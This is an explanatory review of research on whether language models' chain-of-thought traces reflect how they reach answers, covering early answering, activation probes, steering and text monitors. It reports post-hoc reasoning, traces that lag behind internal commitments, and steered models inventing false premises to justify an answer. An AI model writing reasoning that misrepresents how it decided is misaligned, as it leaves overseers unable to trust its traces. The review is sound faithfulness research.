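The test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), published more than a year before the first reasoning models. The researchers, nearly all at Anthropic, prompted a 175-billion-parameter assistant model to "think step by step". Its traces averaged four sentences, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the method.

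For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they sampled 100 traces and cut each one after every sentence. They then plotted how often the forced answer matched the final one against how much of the trace the model had seen. To reduce each curve to one number, they took the area over the curve,

$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(f)\,df$$

where $m(f)$ is the share of forced answers that match when the model has the fraction $f$ of its trace. A higher value means that answers settle later.

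Suppose a model is forced to answer after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of its reasoning trace, and these answers match its full-trace answer 60, 80, 90, 100 and 100 percent of the time. If straight lines join these points, the four segments have average heights of 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.875, so the area over the curve is 0.125. If the match rates are instead 25, 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent, the mean height is about 0.56 and the area over the curve is about 0.44. Lanham and colleagues found an area of about 0.44 for algebra problems.

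| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without → with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil-service exam) | 0.26 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% → 84% |
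| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% → 96% |

Having a trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets where it had the least effect, but more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA. On AQuA, the answer was usually not fixed until the last two sentences of the trace. Part of this late effect may be trivial, because the end of a trace almost always names the chosen option and the model only has to copy it.

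How often a trace changed the answer had little to do with whether it helped. On LogiQA, traces changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A low area over the curve also doesn't prove that the reasoning is dishonest. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" when a model writes it after its conclusion is fixed, and they say such reasoning can still be faithful.

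The researchers also replaced the traces with strings of dots of various lengths, to test whether extra tokens help regardless of their content. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets. The benefit of a trace seems to have come from its content, at least in this model, although the model would rarely have seen long runs of dots in training.

### Measuring probability instead of counting matches

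Counting matches misses changes in confidence. If a model gives 146 a probability of 0.55 halfway through the trace and 0.99 at the end, then 146 is its most likely answer both times and the count shows no change. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore compare the probabilities directly. For a question $q$, steps $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and final answer $a$, the score for cutting the trace just before step $i$ is

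$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.96 after the full trace and 0.03 after the shortened one, the full trace makes it 32 times as likely, and the score is the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.47.

That is also the average score they measured for a version of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, the same model averaged 0.15, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.16. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a yes-or-no answer that starts at even odds can at most double its probability, for a score of 0.69, whereas the probability of a numerical answer can start close to zero. But 0.15 is small even compared with 0.69, so cutting the trace usually made little difference on StrategyQA.

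### Early answering in reasoning models

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied early answering to models that write long traces. They tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at medium and high reasoning effort. There were four tasks:

- 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options.
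- 500 mathematics problems whose answer is a single token.
- 1,000 questions for which the model had to write a search query. Two queries counted as the same answer if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.
- 1,000 requests for which the model had to choose one tool from a list.

After each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers inserted the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, followed by the opening of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. They did the same before the first sentence to get an answer without any reasoning. The table shows how many traces had the same forced answer from start to finish and, for Qwen3-4B, how much text followed the last change in that answer.

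| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, range over all models | Text after the last change, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 50–68% | 555 tokens (36% of the trace) |
| Mathematics | 19% | 8–31% | 847 tokens (43%) |
| Search query | 54% | 54–88% | 148 tokens (65%) |
| Tool selection | 98% | 87–99% | 647 tokens (41%) |

The models nearly always chose the same tool before writing any reasoning as at the end, so the paper's title describes tool selection well. It fits mathematics much less well, because the answer changed at least once in about four in five of Qwen3-4B's mathematics traces. Even in mathematics, a large part of the trace came after the last change.

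The last column appears to cover only traces in which the answer changed, since a trace without any change would count in full and push the percentages much higher. If so, the column covers only about 23 of the 1,000 tool selection traces and understates how much text the models wrote after settling on an answer.

On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 3.6 times per trace on average, but many of these changes reversed within a few sentences. Datta and colleagues smoothed the data by accepting a new answer only after it had held for several sentences, which reduced the average to 0.6 changes. In their headline figures, Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32 percent of queries, and 760 tokens follow the last change. The token count matches the smoothed data; without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550. Smoothing is reasonable if the brief changes are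 noise, but it can also hide a real correction in the model's last few sentences.

They repeated the test on three harder sets, presumably with Qwen3-4B, their default model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, half of the trace came after the last change in the answer, measured without smoothing, but the model got only 5 percent of the questions right. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 16 percent of the trace came after the last change, and the model got 73 percent right. A model may therefore settle on an answer early because the question is easy, or because it guessed and its later reasoning never improved on the guess.

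The drop in accuracy shows more clearly how much the traces contributed. Removing nearly all of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 points on multiple choice and about 60 points on mathematics. Removing only the later part did much less damage. When a probe decided when to stop, the model used about 500 fewer tokens per question and lost about two points on multiple choice and one on mathematics. Larger cuts lowered accuracy more. The paper's text reports a loss of roughly 4 points for saving 1,000 tokens on mathematics, but its tables show losses of 9 and 19 points, depending on the probe, for savings of just over 1,000.

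### Why an unchanged answer can hide useful work

It is tempting to conclude that text is idle if it comes after the last change of answer. Suppose, however, that the pencil trace had the right product from the start:

- Line 3 gives 17 × 12 = 204, and line 4 gives 146.
- Line 5 announces a check.
- Line 6 repeats the multiplication and gets 204 again.

If the reasoning were cut off at line 4 or any later point, the model would still answer 146, so an early-answering test would classify the check as text written after the decision. But the same check corrected the solution in the original version, where line 3 was wrong. A check is useful because it would catch a mistake if there were one, and a trace without a mistake cannot show whether it would.

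Averages have the same problem. Suppose a model checks its work in 100 traces and corrects a mistake in five of them. In the other 95, the answer is the same before and after the check, so nearly all the checking looks redundant. Yet removing it everywhere would lower accuracy by five points. The accuracy lost without a kind of text is therefore a better guide to its value than the share of answers it leaves unchanged. The point or two that Qwen3-4B lost through early stopping may include mistakes that a later check would have caught.

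This argument doesn't show that every check is useful. Some, like the one in line 9 of the original trace, would miss the mistake. To tell a working check from an empty one, researchers have to plant a mistake and see whether the model corrects it. The answer's probability is a weaker clue. A check that raises it from 0.7 to 0.98 has evidently affected the model, but a probability that was already 0.99 can hardly rise.

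Calling an answer settled on the basis of a single trace is also a problem, because we can identify the last change only once the trace is complete. At line 4, the model might have had a one-in-five chance of making a later mistake and reaching a different answer, even though it didn't in this run. Restarting the model many times from the same point, as Du and colleagues did in their study of individual steps, would reveal that risk.

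### Agreement with and without reasoning

The form of early answering that takes the least compute uses a single cut, comparing the model's answer without any trace to its answer after a full one. Lanham and colleagues used this method to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the two answers agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that larger, more capable models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

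Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three open model families (Llama 2, FLAN-T5 and Pythia DPO). They found that some small models often chose the same letter regardless of the question, so their answers would match whether or not they used their reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the agreement rate by the rate at which a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options.

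The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weakest models. Accuracy accounted for 74 percent of the variation between the corrected results, compared with 2.5 percent before the correction. Some link of this kind is unavoidable. Lanham and colleagues' model answered 96 percent of the ARC Easy questions correctly with a trace and 96 percent without one, so the two answers had to agree at least 92 percent of the time, whatever the trace contributed. Bentham and colleagues advise against using the agreement rate to assess faithfulness, since it would make a model look less faithful simply for being good at a task.

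In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's prior belief by the probabilities it gave the options when it answered without reasoning first, and they counted a belief as strong if most of the probability was on one option. To check whether the final answer followed from the reasoning trace, they had four other language models read each trace and vote on which option it supported.

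The model gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when its prior belief was strong. Answers that departed from the trace were more common when that belief was weak. So if "unfaithful" means that the answer doesn't follow from the trace, selecting traces by agreement picks out cases where unfaithfulness is less common. In the most detailed analysis, of Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, strong beliefs also went with shorter traces that argued for the option the model already favoured. The answer and the trace can therefore match because the same belief shaped both.

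Wan and colleagues also gave Mistral and OLMo each other's traces and looked at questions on which the trace contradicted the receiving model's direct answer. On commonsense questions, the models followed the borrowed trace about half the time when their prior belief was strong and about 80 percent of the time when it was weak. A model with a strong prior belief seems to rely less on the text, even though its own traces usually agree with its answers. The agreement rate may still be some evidence of whether a model needed its trace, but it is a poor proxy for whether the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

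Early answering with more than one cut has also been unreliable at identifying individual unfaithful traces. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored detection methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, early answering scored between 10.7 and 63.2 out of 100, with an average of about 41, compared with 32 for random guessing. In seven of the 16 cases, it was worse than guessing or less than five points better.

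The comparison is somewhat unfair to early answering. The experts could judge only the text, since nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning directly. More than half of the traces they labelled unfaithful had gaps or contradictions, which early answering was not designed to find. Shen and colleagues also point out that interventions of this type work only if they affect a step that matters. If a trace contains redundant steps, the model can still reach its answer without one of them.

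### What a forced stop does to the model

*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) shows that models don't always stop reasoning when the experimenter tells them to, contrary to an assumption of early answering. The researchers tested four reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. They used two existing methods to choose a stopping point, inserted the end-of-thinking marker there and let the model continue freely. A model would normally then write a short answer, but some resumed their reasoning and later wrote a second marker, which the researchers call spurious termination.

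| Model | How often reasoning resumed, under the two stopping methods |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2%, 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1%, 3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16%, 28% |
| QwQ-32B | 34%, 23% |

None of the models did this when they ended their thinking on their own. In R1-Distill-14B, a model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, it happened more often as the researchers removed more of the trace, reaching about 40 percent when they removed nearly all of it. The extra text also looked like reasoning. It contained most of the "Wait"s, and it was longer when the cut had removed more of the original trace.

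The resumed reasoning seems to have been useful. Koh and colleagues suppressed much of it by increasing the weight that the model's later computation gave to the inserted marker. R1-Distill-14B's accuracy then fell from 92 to 80 percent on the MATH problems where it had resumed reasoning, and rose slightly on the others. The stopping method had apparently cut at least some of the resumed traces before the model had finished working, even though the answer met the method's criterion for stability or confidence.

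An early-answering experiment that lets a model write freely after the marker can therefore make answers look settled too soon, because the model may do the missing reasoning after the cut. Lanham and colleagues and Datta and colleagues largely avoid this by supplying the opening of the answer. This precaution seems to work. When Koh and colleagues placed an answer box directly after the marker, R1-Distill-14B resumed its reasoning in under 2 percent of cases, down from 16 percent. Without such a precaution, even an answer labeled "without reasoning" may involve some. When the researchers ended QwQ-32B's thinking before it had begun, the model reasoned anyway in 60 percent of cases.

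Supplying the opening of the answer has its own drawback, because it forces the model to answer even in the middle of a calculation. If the model is stopped after line 3 of the pencil trace, it might answer 194 only because that is the last number it wrote. This could explain some of the brief flips that Datta and colleagues smoothed away. What the model writes when interrupted may differ from the answer it was working towards. Probes avoid the interruption because they read the activations while the model continues to write.

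## Can a settled answer be read from activations before the text states it?

On multiple-choice questions, probes can often predict a model's final choice from its activations well before the trace reveals it, and sometimes before the trace begins. When the model has to work through many steps, the answer usually becomes readable only near the end. A correct prediction doesn't show whether the model relies on the information the probe picked up, or whether it would keep the answer if the reasoning went in an unexpected direction.

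### How a probe reads an answer

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Building one for multiple-choice questions takes four steps:

1. Let the model answer many questions with full traces, and save its activations at one layer.
2. Label each trace with the option that the model finally chose, right or wrong.
3. Fit a set of weights that turn the activations into a probability for each option, so that the chosen option gets as high a probability as possible.
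4. Test the weights on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The model does not change while the probe is trained. Researchers keep probes small because a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer itself. If the activations after the pencil problem hold 17, 12 and 58, for example, such a classifier could learn to do the sum, and its success would not show whether the model had done it.

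The simplest probe reads the activations of one token. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), this kind of probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice among four options 31.85 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the traces, which is barely better than the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. The paper's attention probe, which pools activations from all the tokens so far, reached 87.98 percent.

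If $h_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$, the attention probe computes

$$z = \sum_t a_t\, W_v h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(w_q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_s \exp(w_q \cdot h_s)}$$

Here $W_v h_t$ gives token $t$'s score for each option, and $a_t$ is the token's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens give option B scores of 4, 0 and 1, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then B's overall score is 3.3, and a final step converts the overall scores of all four options into probabilities. Training sets $W_v$ and $w_q$ together, so the probe learns both which tokens carry information about the answer and how to read them. The researchers trained the probe on traces cut at random points, which lets it work at any stage of a trace.

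Boppana and colleagues infer that information about the answer sits only at particular tokens. That seems likely, since there is little reason for a comma in the middle of a calculation to carry it. The contrast between the attention and single-token probes may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because they chose the training settings by testing attention probes and then reused those settings for the single-token probe. The settings matter a lot, since the attention probe itself scored as low as 25 percent under others.

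They also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24 percent, which they took as a sign that the probe trained on real labels reads the answer instead of computing it. This is weak evidence, because random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would fail no matter how much computation it could do.

### Three predictions from the same partial trace

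Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They examined the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the larger version of the GPT-OSS model in the previous section. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and tested them on 528 other questions from it. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to 157 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions from GPQA-Diamond.

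At many points along each trace, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

- **Probe:** the attention probe read the activations up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** the model had to choose at once, as in other early-answering experiments.
- **Monitor:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option that the trace seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if it saw no sign of one. Its instructions told it not to solve the question.

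On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were already accurate when the trace began, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the gap between the monitor and the other two methods "performativity". They quantified it by measuring how steeply each method's accuracy rose along the trace and averaging the difference between the slopes.

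| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80 to 95 percent over the trace while the monitor's rises from 35 to 95. The probe gains 0.15 and the monitor gains 0.60, so the rate is 0.45, close to the MMLU-Redux figures. If both rise from 40 to 95 percent, the rate is zero. Since both methods end at similar accuracy, the rate mostly measures how far the monitor lagged behind the probe at the start.

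The rate therefore depends on how cautious the monitor is. It had instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe always had to pick an option and would be right about a quarter of the time by chance. This probably inflates the gap, but it can't explain why R1's rate is so much higher on one set of questions than on the other, because the monitor had the same instructions for both. The contrast is much milder for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. Its probe also transferred less well to GPQA-Diamond, averaging 51 percent accuracy against 68 percent for R1's.

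In one of R1's traces, the question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of over 90 percent as soon as the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

The other question is what Python 3 outputs for a line that begins `print tuple[0]`. The probe first predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, but Python 3 requires parentheses after `print`, so the line is an error. The probe's confidence in B rose to 90 percent as R1 reviewed the options. At step 38, R1 began discussing the differences between the two versions, and the text and the probe's prediction then both changed to another option. Boppana and colleagues present this as genuine reasoning, which it seems to be, but the probe had also been 90 percent confident of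 an answer the model later dropped.

The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux analysis on four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The probes' average accuracy rose from 55 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88 percent for R1. In the smallest model, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the same questions are harder for smaller models, which therefore need more of their written reasoning.

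The probes may account for some of the difference, however. They failed completely at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, and the researchers suspect unstable training. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, but the probes did not. Interrupting the trace may have caused this drop, so the probes seem more reliable here.

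A probe can also be used to end a trace early. Once the probe assigns one option a confidence above a set threshold, the trace stops and that option becomes the answer. With a threshold of 95 percent on MMLU-Redux, R1 kept 97 percent of its original accuracy and used 80 percent fewer tokens. For GPQA-Diamond, the paper reports a token saving of 40 percent in its main text but 30 percent in its abstract. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* summary gives savings of 67.7 percent on MMLU-Redux and 33.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond for R1, and 61.3 and 26.1 percent for GPT-OSS. In all versions, stopping early saves much more on the easier questions. The researchers stress in the summary that by "performative" they don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone.

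### Reconsiderations in confident traces

If expressions of doubt appear even when a model's answer is already settled, they should be about as common in confident traces as in others. Boppana and colleagues tested this on R1's MMLU-Redux traces. They called a trace confident if the probe stayed at 90 percent or more for the final answer throughout, which was true of 215 of 522 traces. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the inflection points, the steps where the text shows a change of course.

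| Inflection points per step | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Confident traces have about two inflection points per hundred steps, compared with four or five in other traces. The ratio was similar for GPT-OSS, with 0.053 inflection points per step in confident traces and 0.096 in the rest.

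In the abstract, the researchers describe inflection points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that. Given the overall rates they report (0.038 per step for R1 and 0.089 for GPT-OSS), confident traces must have contained about 15 percent of R1's inflection points and about 10 percent of GPT-OSS's. The remaining traces did not all contain large shifts either, since that group includes traces in which the probe's confidence climbs steadily from 85 to 99 percent.

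The twofold difference could also arise without any link between a particular doubt and a particular "Wait", if easy questions lead to both more confident probes and fewer changes of course. The labels also don't count stock phrases themselves, because Gemini was instructed to flag only genuine changes of course. A confident trace might therefore contain a routine "Wait, let me double-check" that isn't counted in the table.

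Boppana and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether inflection points occur close to changes in the probe's confidence. They looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points between consecutive steps and checked the ten steps around each jump. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in stretches without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, inflection points sometimes seemed to come before the jumps instead, and changing the window or the jump size altered the results considerably. The researchers found no consistent local timing, so their evidence links doubt in the text to doubt in the activations only at the level of whole traces.

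### From readable to used

A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model might not use it. For example, a probe could presumably read the length of the question from the activations even if the length had no bearing on the answer. To find out whether the information affects the answer, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models from Google's Gemma 2 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. None of them is a reasoning model. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions of four kinds and recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took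 the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question point along $w$, the more the probe favours "yes". One token is enough here, presumably because it is always in the same position and each probe handles only one kind of question.

The table gives the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The last two columns come from separate tests on questions the models had answered correctly. In one test, the researchers replaced the trace with an ellipsis, and in the other they edited it to argue for the wrong answer.

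| Task | AUC before reasoning | Average accuracy gain from a trace | Answer changed without the trace | Answer changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | none | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

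On the first two tasks, writing a trace barely helped the models, and the answer could be read from their activations almost perfectly in advance. The answer was hardest to read on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models work it out while writing.

They then steered the models by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations of every token the model wrote. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$, because a model disturbed enough to guess will change half its yes-or-no answers anyway. The changes from random vectors did level off near 50 percent. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than that in every combination of model and task, most clearly in the two largest models. The paper says steering "often" changed the answer, and the abstract of another version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, puts the figure at over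 50 percent of cases.

In one steered trace, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify the answer that the steering favoured. In another, a model stated correctly that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that false premises chosen to fit the answer show that steering changed the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. But when a language model judged a sample of 200 steered traces, it found false premises supporting the conclusion in 47, true premises with an unsupported conclusion in 40, and both false premises and an unsupported conclusion in 108. General damage to the model's reasoning would also produce traces with both faults.

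Steering shows that the direction $w$ can influence the answer, but not that a commitment made before the trace normally determines what the model concludes. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote the answer itself, so they may partly have just made the word "yes" more likely at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins, but leave that experiment to future work.

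The result also did not extend to GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried. Its answers to the anachronism questions could be read from its activations in advance, with an AUC above 0.9, but steering hardly changed them. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Alternatively, steering may have missed whatever the model does use, so its failure doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information in its activations.

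### Nine models, step by step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the activations with the text at every step, in nine open-weight models and on seven sets of mathematics, logic, planning and science questions. They mostly used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. It uses the model's own last operation to turn a layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. If the correct answer got a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as internally committed to it.

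The score is the share of steps at which this measure agrees with the text about whether the answer has arrived. Suppose that in the original pencil trace the measure rises above 0.3 at line 5 and stays above it. The number 146 first appears at line 7, so the measure and the text disagree at lines 5 and 6, and the score is 80 percent. The average over all models and question sets was 61.9 percent. Individual results ranged from 4.4 percent, for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task, to 91.6 percent. The type of question affected the score more than the model did, and models distilled from R1 did not score consistently higher or lower than Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

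The researchers attribute 58.0 percent of the mismatches to "confabulated" steps, where the model keeps writing after committing to an answer. This figure is hard to accept because their criterion counts any mismatched step where the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. That would include a step where the text has already named the answer and the internal measure stays low. About 85 percent of the steps they counted came from traces in which the internal measure did not lead the text by two steps or more, so many of them probably fit that description.

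A closer check of 1,704 such steps supports the researchers' description. The internal answer never changed during these steps, and its average probability was 0.85. Cutting a trace at one of them also preserved about 8 percentage points more accuracy than cutting it at a random step. Such steps clearly exist, but their share of all mismatches remains uncertain.

One of the paper's own examples shows a further weakness in the measure. In a problem about a minimum value, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the inequality that gives 16, and the logit lens gave the answer a probability of zero. At the next step, the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16" and the probability jumped to 1. The model had presumably done the main reasoning one step earlier. Li and colleagues concede that in mathematics the lens may detect the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

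They too intervened on the activations, by removing the component that corresponds to the answer token. In the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of 20 planning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the effect was 10 percent or less in every model tested. For each problem, they used whichever of four intervention strengths had the largest effect, and some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word. A model that can no longer write the answer word will fail whether or not it had already settled on that answer, so this result is weak evidence of when the answer was settled.

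### The next word or the final answer

A probe that finds an answer in the activations may have found only the word the model is about to write, rather than a settled answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by probing just before a model named a candidate it would later reject. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

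On artificial puzzles with several candidates, the probe could read Qwen3.5-4B's next candidate 96.6 percent of the time, but its final answer only 22.1 percent of the time, barely above the 18.6 percent expected from guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The probe found the final answer in 18 percent of cases sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, in 86 percent one token before, and in 39 percent two tokens after.

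Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, using an attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions, and its results fit that study's findings better. Where the next option named was not the final one, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points and the next-option probe beat its own by 23, the reverse of the order in the earlier test. The final answer was readable even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer only 11.5 percent of the time, so the probe wasn't simply solving the questions.

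The two tests differ in model, task, probe and position. An attempt to vary these separately failed because some probes did not train properly, so what a probe reads has to be checked in each setting. For MMLU questions, at least, the check suggested that the probe reads the final answer.

Han and colleagues also replaced the activations just before one candidate's name in Qwen3.5-4B's puzzle traces with those from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without the swap. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, and their attempt to steer the final answer failed its preliminary check.

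### A first guess and a decision

Even if a probe can read the final answer from a model's activations and the model uses that answer, it is settled only if the model would keep it. Predicting the final answer on most questions shows that the model usually keeps its first guess, but is much weaker evidence of whether that guess could have changed.

On the anachronism questions, Cox and colleagues could read the answer from activations almost perfectly before the trace, and the answer rarely depended on having a trace. Yet an edited trace that argued for the opposite answer changed it more than half the time in every model. The researchers describe such answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still overturn them.

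Early signals are also much weaker when a question takes several steps to answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two Qwen models over twelve tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. In a model they had trained on these tasks, the probe's accuracy stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing while the model counted, and passed 90 percent only after the last digit. That makes sense, because one more digit can always reverse the answer. On easier questions, the probes picked up an early signal, which Xu and colleagues call a coarse gist and not a plan, but the predictions became stable only near the end.

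If guesses and decisions differ inside the model, a probe might tell them apart. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tried this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) with GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model. They used early answering to label each sentence of a trace by whether the model had no confident answer yet, a confident answer it later dropped, or its final answer. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, confidence typically jumped in a single sentence, with the largest rise about 4.6 times the next largest. Before the jump, many traces passed through one or more wrong guesses, with an average probability of 0.69.

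Attention probes trained on these labels could often tell a passing guess from the final answer. On MATH-500, they signalled a final answer too early in only 2 to 16 percent of traces, depending on the model, although they missed the final answer in a quarter of the Gemma model's traces. This suggests that the activations encode more than the answer the model currently favours. They may not encode commitment separately, though, because a model that has found its answer tends to start checking and summing up, and a probe could be detecting that change.

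Scalena and colleagues also report that the model family affects the timing more than difficulty does. The Gemma model often reached its final answer after 13 to 23 percent of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent. This hardly conflicts with *Reasoning Theater*, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found most of the performative text on those easy questions.

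## Do "wait" and "aha" mark real corrections?

"Wait" and "aha" sometimes mark real corrections, but not reliably. One widely studied model writes "Wait" more often in traces that end in a wrong answer, and across many models most reconsiderations leave the answer unchanged. The first finding doesn't show that reconsidering causes errors, because the problems that prompt it are also ones the model is likely to get wrong. The second doesn't show that reconsidering is useless, because a check that nearly always confirms the answer can still correct a few wrong ones.

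### The "aha moment" in R1-Zero

The belief that these words mark corrections comes in large part from one line. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that an intermediate version of R1-Zero had stopped partway through a solution to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment", as quoted in *Understanding Aha Moments*. During the same training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

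Others soon described the line as a sign of a new ability. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains the aha moment as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier content, and says "wait" and "alternatively" often signal its use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, says the model learned to pause and re-evaluate without explicit instruction.

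Accuracy and reconsideration rose together in R1-Zero, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Most of the models that Kou and colleagues followed through similar training improved greatly without adopting the word. Better evidence has to come from what a model does after writing it.

### More "waits" in wrong traces

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of right and wrong traces from three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek distilled R1-32B from R1 with about 800,000 examples. Other researchers made s1.1-32B with only about 1,000 R1 traces. QwQ-32B had much more training, including reinforcement learning.

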